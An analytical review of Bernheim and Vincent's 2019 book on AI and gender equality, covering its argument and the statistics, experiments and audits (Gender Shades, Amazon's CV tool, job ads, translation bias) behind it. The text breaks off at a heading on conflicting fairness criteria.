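# "L'intelligence artificielle, pas sans elles!" by Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent (2019)

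## The book, its authors and its argument

*L'intelligence artificielle, pas sans elles !* (roughly "Artificial intelligence, not without women") is a French book about artificial intelligence (AI) and gender equality. Belin published it in March 2019 in "Égale à égal", a series from the association Laboratoire de l'égalité. The biologists Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent wrote the book, and the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani wrote the preface. Bernheim and Vincent argue that AI systems reproduce society's stereotypes and pass on its inequalities, but that people can also use AI to reduce those inequalities.

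The series favours very short books. *Les hommes veulent-ils l'égalité ?* (Jean, 2015), on whether men want equality, has 71 pages, and so does Christine Détrez's volume on women forgotten by history, the arts and the sciences, according to a reading list from the French national library (BnF, 2022). That format suits an essay with a clear thesis better than a survey of research. On EMBL's *Outreach* page, Vincent's research group writes that Bernheim and Vincent's book is for the general public, was reprinted three times within a few months and sold several thousand copies. *Aude Bernheim*, a portrait by Inserm, the French institute for medical research, also lists decision-makers among its intended readers.

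### The authors and the Laboratoire de l'égalité

Bernheim and Vincent are biologists, not AI researchers. Bernheim wrote her doctorate at the Institut Pasteur on CRISPR-Cas, a family of systems that bacteria use to fight off viruses, and now leads a laboratory on bacterial immunity. According to the Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *VINCENT Flora*, Vincent trained as an agricultural engineer, studied marine plankton for her doctorate and went on to lead a group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg. Bernheim has worked with algorithms in her own field. She and a doctoral student built one that identifies the antiviral defences in a bacterium's genome, and they applied it to more than 21,000 genomes. On gender and AI, however, Bernheim and Vincent's article and slides rely on other people's studies, so their case depends on the quality of those studies.

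Bernheim and Vincent's activism began with a video about women in science, which won a European competition while Bernheim was a master's student. In 2013 they founded WAX Science ("What About Xperiencing Science"), an association that promotes science without gender stereotypes. Its volunteers make exhibitions, workshops and teaching kits that anyone can use for free. They also developed ItCounts, an app for counting the women and men in a team or meeting. According to EMBL, the association grew to 40 active volunteers and a budget of 50,000 euros.

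The Laboratoire de l'égalité is an older and more political body. According to the business directory Motherbase, it was created in 2010 and works on equality in working, economic, civic and family life. Its mission statement, on makesense's *Laboratoire de l'Egalité* page, focuses on work, with the aim of alerting the public and decision-makers and making proposals on equality in employment. One result is *Egalité femmes* (2021), a guide for employers that the association coordinated and three government departments helped to write.

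Bernheim and Vincent both sat on the Laboratoire's orientation committee. Their English slides for a talk, *Artificial intelligence, not without her !*, credit Annie Batlle as director of the series at Belin. A reading list on the French teaching site Pixees (2020) lists her as a third author, but Bernheim and Vincent's own credit is the better guide to her role. The association Arborus names the Laboratoire as the publisher of both the book and the Pact, a set of proposals that followed the book. The Laboratoire, a campaigning association, therefore backs the book, and its concern with employment fits the examples Bernheim and Vincent use in their talks and articles, such as CVs, salaries and job advertisements.

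### From laboratory mice to software

Bernheim and Vincent came to AI through the problem of bias in their own discipline. They had learned how bias affects research from the website of Gendered Innovations, the programme of the Stanford historian of science Londa Schiebinger, who asks scientists and engineers to include sex and gender as variables in research and design. Their article *Mixité et intelligence artificielle*, published in Hommes & Libertés (2019) the month the book came out, reduces this approach to two questions for developers. Does my product reach both women and men? If so, does it affect them differently?

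Most of the examples they give for it have nothing to do with computers. Researchers should study the side effects of drugs in both male and female mice. Mice also react differently when a man or a woman handles them, so the experimenter's sex can alter a measurement. The best bus routes for a city change once planners separate the travel data by sex. Car makers need crash-test dummies that aren't all built like a standard 70-kilo man.

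The crash-test dummy's designers left women out by using one body as the model for everyone. They need not have held any view about women, and the remedy is to add the missing bodies. The mice that respond to their handler are closer to Bernheim and Vincent's view that programmers influence the programs they write. A program that gives women's CVs a lower score does have women in its data, but the data record how employers treated them, so more data of the same kind would not help. The analogy with gendered innovations is therefore strongest for products that their makers never tested on women, and weaker for systems that imitate human decisions.

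The debt also explains how Bernheim and Vincent rank their claims. They call the absence of women from science and technology a fundamental problem, but write that the discussion has to go beyond it and bring sex and gender into the design of the technology itself. A reader could accept that demand while rejecting everything they believe about the effect of mixed teams.

### The French debate around the Villani report

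The book joined a discussion already under way. The French data protection authority had opened a national debate on the ethics of algorithms in 2017, and in March 2018 Villani delivered his report to the Prime Minister, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"). Villani and his co-authors proposed a strategy for France and Europe and wrote at length about ethics. According to minutes of the Assemblée nationale, Villani had also presented the report, before the book appeared, to a joint meeting of the two chambers' delegations for women's rights and the parliamentary office for science, where the deputies Céline Calvez and Stéphane Viry presented their own report on women and science.

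The Villani report's "Discrimination Impact Assessment" is directly relevant to Bernheim and Vincent's argument. Besse (2018) pointed out in *IA Éthique* that this assessment measures effects on groups, whereas French law and the European data protection regulation treat discrimination as something that happens to an individual. This matters in practice because a woman rejected by a program sees only her own rejection. Someone has to compare the results for many women and many men to tell whether the program treats them differently.

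By early 2019, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* was also available in French. Télécom ParisTech's *Algorithmes*, a multidisciplinary paper on bias, discrimination and fairness, appeared in February 2019. Bernheim and Vincent added a narrower focus on gender, in a form that would reach people who would never open a technical paper.

### How a program learns from old CVs

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem. The book's definition seems to be similar, judging from a quotation in *Des Elles pour le Numérique* (2021), an exhibition booklet by Bordeaux Métropole and Université de Bordeaux that draws on the book. An employer could write such instructions by hand to sort job applications. The rules might set aside anyone without an engineering degree and add two points for five years of experience, and anyone who read them could object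 to them.

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples, called its training data, so programmers don't have to write every rule by hand. The training data for a hiring program might be ten years of applications, each marked with whether the applicant got the job. The program adjusts the weights it gives to the words and facts in the CVs until its scores match the past decisions as closely as possible. It then uses the same weights to score new applicants.

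Suppose an employer holds 1,000 old applications, of which 100 led to a job. The word "women's", as in "women's football team", appears in 50 of them, and one of those 50 applicants got the job. Their success rate was 2 per cent, against 10.4 per cent (99 out of 950) for everyone else. A program that has to predict the old decisions will be more accurate if it subtracts points for the word, even though no programmer wrote that rule. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file does not remove the rule, because the word still indicates it. If nothing about the job justifies the difference, this is gender bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays women and men that the system's purpose does not justify.

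Onisep's *L'intelligence artificielle, avec elles !*, a text from the French careers guidance agency that names the book as its source, gives a simpler account. Amazon had hired almost only men for technical posts, so its trial program learned to treat technical jobs as men's jobs. But hiring few women does not by itself make a program biased. If 5 of the 50 applicants in the example had got a job, and 95 of the other 950, both rates would be 10 per cent. Men could still hold nearly all the posts, but the word would predict nothing and the program would have no basis for penalising it. A shortage of women does lead to bias when developers train a program only on successful CVs and have it look for similar ones. Otherwise the bias comes from past decisions in which women had a lower chance than men.

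### The argument, step by step

The order of the argument is clearest from the authors' talks. Bernheim gave a 52-minute lecture, *Artificial intelligence, not without her!*, for the doctoral college of the Paris university PSL. She spent fifteen minutes on the shortage of women in AI, eight on how AI reproduces inequalities, twelve and a half on fighting unconscious bias, and seven on AI as a means to equality. The slides by both authors follow the same order.

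The slides start with the workforce. Women are a small minority in computing, about one student in ten on French university courses. The slides attribute this to stereotypes that persist through school and university, impostor syndrome, differences in how referees write about women and men, and the sexism of geek culture. The central question of the argument follows: "AI is a sexist field but does it mean AI IS sexist ?"

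Bernheim and Vincent argue that social stereotypes can pass into algorithms, which they call "sexist contagion". Their article describes a white engineer of about thirty who writes a face recognition program, tries it on himself and his colleagues, adjusts it and declares that it works. They write that having someone on the team whose face the program failed to recognise would "perhaps" have been enough to reveal the problem. Bias can enter through training data that does not resemble the product's users, for example when nine faces in ten are men's. It can also enter when developers turn a goal into a formula or decide which errors are acceptable. Because programmers share code and data freely, one team's mistake can spread to many others.

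The choice of formula is the least obvious of these, and Bernheim and Vincent explain it with a program that must select the best pupil in a class. One pupil's marks rise from 8 to 16 out of 20 over the year, averaging 12, while another scores 15 throughout. The first does better on the final exam and on progress, the second on the yearly average. A developer who combines the three measures has to decide how much each one counts, and that decision can't be derived from data. Bernheim and Vincent consider such choices political and social, and they think the risk of bias is greatest when the people making them have no training in spotting stereotypes, including their own.

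The link between the shortage of women and biased AI is plausible for face recognition, since a more varied team would probably have tried the program on more varied faces. It is weaker for the hiring program. The weights come from the employer's past decisions and would be the same whoever started the training; a woman on the team could only make it more likely that someone checks. Bernheim and Vincent's "perhaps" is therefore justified, and the Bordeaux booklet keeps it. Onisep drops it and states that the lack of women in design teams partly explains the sexism of AI.

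As a remedy, Bernheim and Vincent want developers to ask what the training data contain, how they evaluated the program and whether its predictions put some groups at a disadvantage. They concede in Hommes & Libertés that no perfectly fair algorithm exists, so someone must set thresholds and accept compromises. They finish by presenting AI as a tool for equality. It can help diagnose inequality, for example by measuring the presence of women in films, and it can create new material, such as texts on women whom Wikipedia has left out. In their slides, they also suggest programs that recommend equal numbers of women and men for a job. This last idea departs from the argument's starting point, since such a program is no more neutral than the one it replaces because its designers have openly chosen a different goal.

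### Copying, strengthening and spreading

Inserm describes the danger as "reproducing, or even amplifying" stereotypes. Bernheim and Vincent use "reproduces and propagates" in their slides. That AI reproduces stereotypes, that it amplifies them and that it propagates them are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A system may simply copy an inequality. Tubaro (2019), in *Sélectionné.e par une IA*, described a program from the 1980s that selected medical students from about 2,500 applications a year. Its decisions matched those of the human selectors in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, and it was systematically biased against women and ethnic minorities. Its accuracy was part of the problem, because the more closely a program imitates biased selectors, the more biased it is. Tubaro also noted that the algorithm made the human bias explicit. To show that a program has copied a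 bias, a researcher has to compare its decisions with the human decisions it imitates.

The claim that AI strengthens bias is a larger one. It means that a system's output shows a stronger link between gender and a trait than its training data did, which is called bias amplification. Quartz's *How to fix bias in AI* (2020) explains why this can happen: a program gains accuracy by favouring the patterns of the majority. Suppose 80 out of 100 engineers in the training data are men, and a program must guess an engineer's sex with no other information. If it guesses "man" at random 80 per cent of the time, it will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases. If it always guesses "man", it will be right in 80 per cent. The more accurate method therefore raises the share of men from 80 per cent in the data to 100 per cent in the output. The effect shrinks when the program has better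 information about each person, and it need not occur at all when the program reports probabilities instead of a single answer. A skewed output is evidence of amplification only if it is more skewed than the training data.

An inequality can also spread without growing stronger. A recruiter who sees 200 women a year and wrongly rejects 5 in every 100 will wrongly reject 10. A program with the same error rate that screens 20,000 women will wrongly reject 1,000. If the next employer has bought the same program, the applicants also lose the chance that another recruiter will judge them differently. Evidence of this spread has to come from how many organisations use a system and for which decisions, which a laboratory test of the program cannot show. The word "propagates" fits this claim best, as does Bernheim and Vincent's remark about programmers who reuse one another's biased data without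 checking the consequences.

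## Counts, surveys and experiments on women in AI

Bernheim and Vincent begin with the shortage of women in computing. In Hommes & Libertés they write that women make up 10 per cent of university computing students in France and 11 per cent of students in computing and communication at engineering schools. In their slides they add that women hold 12 per cent of jobs in the digital sector, excluding marketing and communication, and that 56 per cent of women in technical jobs leave the field, twice the rate for men. They also report that women have won 3 of the 65 Turing prizes, computing's highest award, since 1966. The figures for students and jobs are about right, but the 12 and the 56 per cent don't always refer to the groups they seem to.

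### What the percentages count

The student figures are well supported. In *Femmes et Informatique*, Gaudel and Rozoy (2017) put women at 9 per cent of computing students at universities in 2013 and 13 per cent of those at engineering schools in 2012. They gathered part of the engineering-school data through their own survey and call it indicative, so the gap between 13 and 11 per cent means little.

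The wording in the slides is a bigger problem, because it changes the figure to "11% of women engineers choose computer sciences". If a school has 280 women, and 11 of the 100 students who take computing are women, then women are 11 per cent of the computing class, but only about 4 per cent of the school's women have chosen computing.

The 12 per cent figure also appears in the Villani report, where women hold 33 per cent of all jobs in the French digital sector and about 12 per cent excluding support functions. It therefore covers all kinds of technical staff, most of whom may not work on AI. The Laboratoire de l'égalité nevertheless applies it to employees in AI in its *Pacte pour une intelligence artificielle égalitaire entre les femmes et les hommes* (the Pact), and a page later to technical jobs in the digital sector.

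More recent figures come from the proceedings of a March 2024 conference on women and AI at the French Senate (Darcos, Lavarde and colleagues, 2024). Darcos, a senator, took her worldwide figures from a UNESCO network of women working on ethical AI. The American figures below are official statistics that Ashcraft, McLain and Eger (2016) compiled in *Women in Tech* for the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT).

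| Group | Women's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| University computing students, France | 9% | 2013 | Gaudel and Rozoy |
| Computing students at engineering schools, France | 13% | 2012 | Gaudel and Rozoy |
| Pupils taking computing as a lycée speciality, France | 14.6% | 2022 | Darcos and colleagues |
| Computer engineers, France | 18% | cited in 2024 | Darcos and colleagues |
| Technical staff in machine-learning companies, worldwide | 20% | cited in 2024 | Darcos and colleagues |
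| AI researchers, worldwide | 12% | cited in 2024 | Darcos and colleagues |
| Professional software developers, worldwide | 6% | cited in 2024 | Darcos and colleagues |
| Software developers, United States | 18% | 2015 | Ashcraft and colleagues |
| All computing occupations, United States | 25% | 2015 | Ashcraft and colleagues |

The 12 per cent figure also appears for AI researchers worldwide, but they are a different group from the French technical workforce, so the match does not make the Pact's first use of the number correct. The 6 per cent for software developers is hard to reconcile with the American 18 per cent, probably because the two rest on different definitions or samples. Sarah Cohen-Boulakia, who runs training at Paris-Saclay's AI institute, gave the nearest thing to a count for AI courses in France. She said at the Senate that women make up about 20 per cent of the AI speciality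 at the engineering school CentraleSupélec. Women are a small minority on all these measures.

The 56 per cent is the least accurate of Bernheim and Vincent's figures. It matches a 2008 American study by Hewlett and colleagues. Ashcraft and colleagues report it as the share of women in technology who leave their *organisation* in mid-career, after 10 to 20 years of work, and NCWIT's *Demographics on Technical Women* says they "leave their employers". "Twice the rate for men" seems to come from another comparison in the same study, where the quit rates in high-tech companies were 41 per cent for women and 17 per cent for men.

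Of every 100 women who left a private employer in science, engineering or technology, 49 went on using their training: 22 became self-employed, 17 moved to government or a non-profit and 10 joined a start-up. The other 51 took a job outside these fields or stopped working. If the same split holds for the 56 per cent, about 29 women in 100 gave up technical work.

Other research better supports the idea behind the figure. Ashcraft and colleagues also cite a study by Glass and colleagues in which about half of women in science and engineering jobs, mostly in computing or engineering, had left those fields after about 12 years. Only about 20 per cent of women in other professions left theirs over 30 years. It is therefore fair to say that American evidence shows half of women leaving the field, but the study that produced the 56 per cent figure does not show this. At the Senate, Hélène Deckx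 van Ruys of the Laboratoire de l'égalité said that 50 per cent of women leave the profession after eight to ten years, but she named no source.

### The fall since the 1980s and its causes

Women once made up a much larger share of computing students and workers. According to Gaudel and Rozoy, computing was among the courses with the most women at French engineering schools in 1983. At the technical institute in Nantes, the share of women among computing students fell from 60 per cent in 1980 to 10 per cent in 2002. In the United States, women's share of computing jobs peaked at 36 per cent in 1991, while their share of degrees in many other sciences kept rising. A fixed difference in ability or taste between women and men can't explain a fall as steep as the one in Nantes.

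Bernheim and Vincent blame stereotypes, sexism and geek culture. The booklet by Bordeaux Métropole and Université de Bordeaux adds that in the 1980s, advertisements and films such as *WarGames* (1983) and *Revenge of the Nerds* (1984) presented computers as something for boys. Gaudel and Rozoy describe a similar hypothesis, that the first home computers and the computer clubs of the time became male territory.

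The Nantes data give the geek-culture explanation some support because they rule out two rival explanations. The number of women admitted followed the number who applied, so selection panels had not started turning women away, and the women who entered succeeded. Fewer women were applying, which points to a change in how they saw the subject. The timing also fits, but the data come from one department and other things besides home computers changed in those years, so they don't prove the explanation.

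Part of the cause also arises well before adolescence. Elyes Jouini, who holds a UNESCO chair on women and science, told the Senate that in French research, girls and boys start primary school with the same skills in mathematics, but a gap has opened by the middle of the second year. He added that women are 55 per cent of students in scientific courses in Tunisia and 25 per cent in South Korea, so the shortage depends heavily on the country.

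Surveys can show how common an experience is, but they are less able to show what it caused. The Bordeaux booklet cites a 2017 survey in which 70 per cent of women reported sexist behaviour during their computing studies. This is a serious finding about the courses, but it can't explain why other women never enrolled, because the survey did not ask them. The French planning body Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025) surveyed 1,500 people aged 11 to 17 for a report on gender stereotypes, which it describes as still deeply rooted. To link a stereotype to a career, researchers would have to follow the same children until they chose their studies.

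Comparing women who stayed in engineering with women who left is more informative. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a study of about 5,500 women with engineering degrees, some of whom had left the field. Those who left were as interested in engineering, as confident in their skills and as likely to have children as those who stayed, but they reported less training, less support from managers and more behaviour that undermined them. This suggests that impostor syndrome, which Bernheim and Vincent call devastating, is not the main reason women leave engineering, and it supports their point about sexism at work. However, the study relied on the women's own accounts of their workplaces, and someone who has quit a job may remember it more harshly.

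French schools have run equality programmes for more than 40 years, according to the Inspection générale des finances, yet women make up only 25 per cent of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The inspectors note that these programmes long focused on career guidance and hardly addressed how teachers teach.

### How other programmers judge women's code

The Bordeaux booklet also offers evidence of discrimination against women who already write software. According to the booklet, researchers showed that women's coding suggestions were judged better than men's, except when people learned that women had written them. This summary of *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) is wrong in several ways.

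Terrell and colleagues studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes, called pull requests, to one another's projects. A project's owner can accept or refuse each one. GitHub does not ask for users' gender, so the researchers looked up email addresses on the social network Google+ and identified about 1.4 million users as women or men. They compared about three million pull requests made between June 2010 and April 2015. Owners accepted 78.7 per cent of the women's pull requests and 74.6 per cent of the men's. The women's changes were larger on average, so the difference was not simply due to women proposing easier ones. Terrell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that women who get as far as contributing to such projects are, on average, more competent than the men.

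The results differ for outsiders, people who neither own a project nor regularly collaborate on it. The researchers compared outsiders whose name and picture showed their gender with outsiders whose profile gave no clue. When gender was visible, the acceptance rate was 12.0 per cent lower for women and 3.8 per cent lower for men. When the researchers matched women's and men's pull requests on other characteristics, the acceptance rate among outsiders whose gender was visible was only 1.2 per cent higher for men than for women.

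The booklet therefore turns a result about outsiders into one about all women and leaves out the fall in men's acceptance rate. Users chose their own profiles, and people who show their face may differ from people who don't, but the booklet gives the impression of an experiment in which someone revealed the contributors' gender. ScienceAlert also left out the fall for men when it reported an early version of the study, then added an update after critics pointed this out. A correct summary would be that owners accepted women's code slightly more often overall, with signs of a small bias against women they did not know.

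Experiments can get closer to the cause. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) combines experiments with administrative data on how the technology industry evaluates people, and its results highlight the role of personal interaction. If bias appears mainly when people meet, a study of written pull requests will miss much of it.

### Do mixed teams build less biased systems?

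The absence of women programmers can make AI sexist only if programs turn out differently depending on who writes them, and unfair treatment of women programmers does not show that they do. Bernheim and Vincent claim only that a more varied team would "perhaps" have caught the face recognition failures that the researcher Joy Buolamwini found. The Laboratoire goes further in the Pact, where it calls the absence of women one of the key reasons for the sexism of algorithms.

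Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the question in an experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29 per cent of them women. Roughly four in five were taking an intensive university course and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer had to write a program to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew the true scores, which came from an OECD international survey of adult skills. They could also change only a person's gender in the file and see whether the prediction changed.

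Chance decided which of four groups each engineer joined:

- The first received biased training data. In a short abstract, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (2020), the researchers describe this as a sample of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting such samples.

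Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Cowgill and colleagues give no percentage split between data and programmers in their four-page summary. Their figure of one third is the share of the benefit of better data that arose because engineers who received it worked harder, not the share of the bias that programmers caused. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. The guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it.

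The researchers found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's. They also found no evidence of less bias in programs by engineers from ethnic minorities, or by engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that women write fairer code because they are women.

Mixed teams could still help, because two men's programs tended to make the same errors. If two men's programs both overestimate an applicant's score by 4 points, their average is also 4 points too high. If a woman's program underestimates the same applicant by 2 points, averaging it with one of the men's leaves an error of only 1 point. This makes the result more accurate, but not necessarily fairer to women. If all the programs learned from the same data to mark women down by 5 points, averaging their scores will not remove that penalty.

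VentureBeat confused these two results when it covered the study. The web address of its article still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. VentureBeat corrected the text to say that everyone was about equally biased individually, but that men were more likely to share the same errors.

The experiment leaves part of Bernheim and Vincent's argument untested. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed the "teams" afterwards by averaging predictions, so nobody could look at a colleague's program and object. The task also differed from face recognition, where developers can try the program on themselves.

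Later studies of real teams rely on what their members say. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) conducted 25 interviews with staff on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The staff said that diverse teams were better at spotting bias and questioning assumptions. The researchers chose projects that were available to them and did not measure whether the resulting systems were less biased. Another case study, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), lists a team of similar people as one warning sign of bias. This includes similarity in professional background as well as demographics, so by this standard a team with equal numbers of women and men could still be too uniform. Both studies make the mechanism more believable, but neither compares the systems that mixed and single-sex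 teams build for the same task, which would be needed to support the claim.

### Access to good jobs

The Pact also argues that women should have access to AI jobs because the sector is growing and the jobs are well paid and respected. This argument does not depend on the evidence above, and would hold even if women's programs were as biased as men's. It is also a safer basis for equality, because nobody asks men to prove that they write fairer code before they get a job. The relevant evidence is about who enters the field, how colleagues treat them and why they leave.

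It also matters which jobs women get. The Laboratoire notes in the Pact that women do most of the repetitive, badly paid "click work" of labelling images and sorting data to train AI systems. A company could raise the share of women working on AI by hiring more women for this work, without giving any women access to the jobs the argument is about.

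## Documented cases, audits and the mathematics of fairness

Bernheim and Vincent trace a program's bias to its training data, its goal, the errors its developers accept and the reuse of code and data, as well as to who writes it. The cases they cite range from an audit of commercial products to one man's rejected passport photo.

### How bias enters a program

Collections of faces show the effect of unrepresentative data most clearly. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections that developers use to test facial analysis and found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in them had lighter skin. It also cites an estimate that men made up 77.5 per cent of the faces in a third collection, long the standard test for face recognition. The developers of one system reported 97.35 per cent accuracy on that collection, without separate figures for women and men. With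 that share of men, a program would still score 97.4 per cent if it were correct for 99 per cent of the men and only 92 per cent of the women.

Every team that tests its program on the same collection gets the same misleadingly good result. The makers of some large collections also used a face-detection program to find the photographs, so any kind of face that the detector tends to miss will be rare in the collection and in the training data of every program that learns from it.

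The choice of goal can matter even when the data are perfect. In Bernheim and Vincent's example of the best pupil, suppose that three pupils have these marks out of 20:

| Pupil | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Yearly average | Progress | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Léa | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 | +2 | 18 |
| Inès | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | +2 | 15 |
| Hugo | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | +8 | 13 |

Léa has the highest final exam score, Inès the highest yearly average and Hugo the most progress. If the developer gives the three measures equal weight, Léa wins with 33 points, against 32 for Inès and 31 for Hugo. If the average counts double, Inès beats Léa by 47 to 46. If progress counts double, Hugo wins with 39.

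None of these rules mentions sex. But if girls in a school had better yearly averages and boys did better in final exams, the developer's choice of weights would affect how many girls won. Whether that is gender bias depends on the purpose of the prize. If the prize is for steady work, using the yearly average is justified, even if more girls than boys win.

Developers also have to decide which errors to accept. Most programs produce a score, and someone must set the threshold above which a person passes. If an employer raises the threshold for an interview from 60 to 70, fewer unsuitable applicants get through, but more suitable ones miss out. The change harms women more than men if suitable women tend to score between 60 and 70. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the companies they tested had set such thresholds themselves and gave customers no way to adjust them.

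### Amazon's CV program

In *Hommes & Libertés*, Bernheim and Vincent give four examples of sexist contagion: weaker face recognition for women, stereotyped machine translation, lower pay offers and penalised CVs. The CV example comes from a press report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

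Dastin's sources said that a team in Edinburgh had been building the program since 2014. It consisted of 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and rated applicants from one to five stars. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed".

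Bernheim and Vincent date the discovery to 2015, when Amazon noticed the bias. The public learned of it only in October 2018, five months before the book came out. Amazon had removed the effect of these terms, with no guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect, and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The program also recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

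Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report is good evidence that a hiring program can learn a rule against women. It gives no figure for the size of the penalty or the number of women affected, so it can't show how much harm this program did.

### Advertisements for well-paid jobs

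Bernheim and Vincent write that Google's targeted job advertisements offer women lower-paid jobs. The study closest to this claim is Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. The researchers created 1,000 simulated users, set half to "female" and half to "male" in Google's advertising settings, and had them all visit the same 100 job websites. They then recorded which advertisements appeared on the *Times of India* website.

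Advertisements from a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male profiles and 318 times for the female ones. Profiles were assigned a gender at random, so the gender setting must have caused the difference. However, the study did not compare the pay of jobs offered to women and men. This was the only one of the five experiments on gender to give a statistically significant result. When the researchers repeated it two months later, the same advertisements appeared only 48 times, always for male profiles. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible.

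More recent support for the claim comes from France. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the country's independent rights watchdog, ruled on how Facebook distributes job advertisements. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), the watchdog found that the system treats users differently because of their gender and called this indirect sex discrimination. Global Witness, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures brought the case, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejects the ruling. The ruling concerns a different company from Bernheim and Vincent's example, but it deals with real job advertisements, which the Google study did not.

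### Facial analysis and the rejected passport photo

Buolamwini and Gebru's audit is the strongest of the cases. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products had to guess each person's sex. They got it wrong for the following shares of each group:

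| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three products did worse on women than on men, but an average for all women would hide most of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the sample but 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. Poor photographs do not fully explain this, because the pattern was similar among the South African members alone, whose pictures had consistent poses and lighting.

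The audit supports the claim about unrepresentative data less directly, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors but not trace their cause. They suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from the one Bernheim and Vincent describe, which is recognising who someone is. On recognition, Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues, which found lower accuracy for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. Bernheim and Vincent's statement was therefore sound in 2019, but figures from 2017 can't show how well today's products work.

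The case of Richard Lee is much weaker. In 2016 the New Zealand government's online photo checker rejected his passport picture because his eyes were supposedly closed. Reuters' *New Zealand passport robot tells applicant of Asian descent to open eyes* (2016) quotes an official who said that this was a generic error message, that the lighting was uneven and that up to 20 per cent of photos sent online failed for various reasons. The checker accepted a later photo. Rappler's *'Racist' robot rejects Asian-face passport photo* (2016) reports that officials called the rejection a computer error, not discrimination. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing rejection rates for applicants of Asian and European descent. Lee is also a man, so his case can illustrate a failure to test on varied faces, but not one that affects women in particular.

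### Machine translation

Bernheim and Vincent give no source for what they say about stereotyped translation, but later research supports much of it. An English sentence about "the nurse" may not reveal the nurse's sex, but a French translator has to choose between *infirmier* and *infirmière*. A translation program faces the same choice and usually uses the masculine.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested language models on sentences with no clue to a person's gender. Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine about 85 per cent of the time. TowerInstruct, a version further trained to follow instructions, still did so about 75 per cent of the time. On a standard test where the sentence does reveal the gender, Llama 2 was right in 80.8 per cent of the masculine cases but only 23.3 per cent of the feminine ones. These mistakes are worse than a masculine default in ambiguous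 sentences, because the sentence contains the information needed to get the gender right. Both models tested for *ConGA* (2026) also translated ambiguous English nouns as masculine far more often than as feminine.

A program with a masculine default makes both the engineer and the nurse masculine, whereas one that follows stereotypes makes the engineer a man and the nurse a woman. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found both effects in translations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The models' choices reflected real differences between occupations to a limited extent, but the masculine default was stronger. The paper attributes this default partly to grammar, because languages such as Spanish and French use the masculine as the general form. Bernheim and Vincent's claim still holds, although "stereotyped" describes only part of the problem.

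### A measured case of amplification

None of these cases shows amplification in the strict sense, which requires comparing a program's output with its training data. In a March 2026 interview with ULaval Nouvelles, the management professor Gaëlle Falcon used Amazon's program as an example of amplification. But Dastin does not say how often Amazon's recruiters had rejected women in the past, so the program's rejections cannot be compared with theirs. Falcon also said that the program had rejected men who had studied in a feminist programme, a detail that is not in Dastin's report.

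In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the person performing it. For each activity, they compared women's share of the people shown in the training data with their share in the program's labels for new photographs of the same kind. Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training data and 84 per cent in the program's output, an amplification of 17 percentage points. For "serving", men's share fell from 40 to 12 per cent.

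These are extreme examples. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities (45.75 per cent) showed any. In a second test, on objects that appear near people, the average was 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. The effect was larger where the training data were very unequal.

In 2019, Bernheim and Vincent could therefore have cited good evidence that AI *can* amplify gender bias. The evidence came from two image-labelling programs of a now-dated kind, which did not amplify every bias they learned.

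### Why fairness criteria conflict

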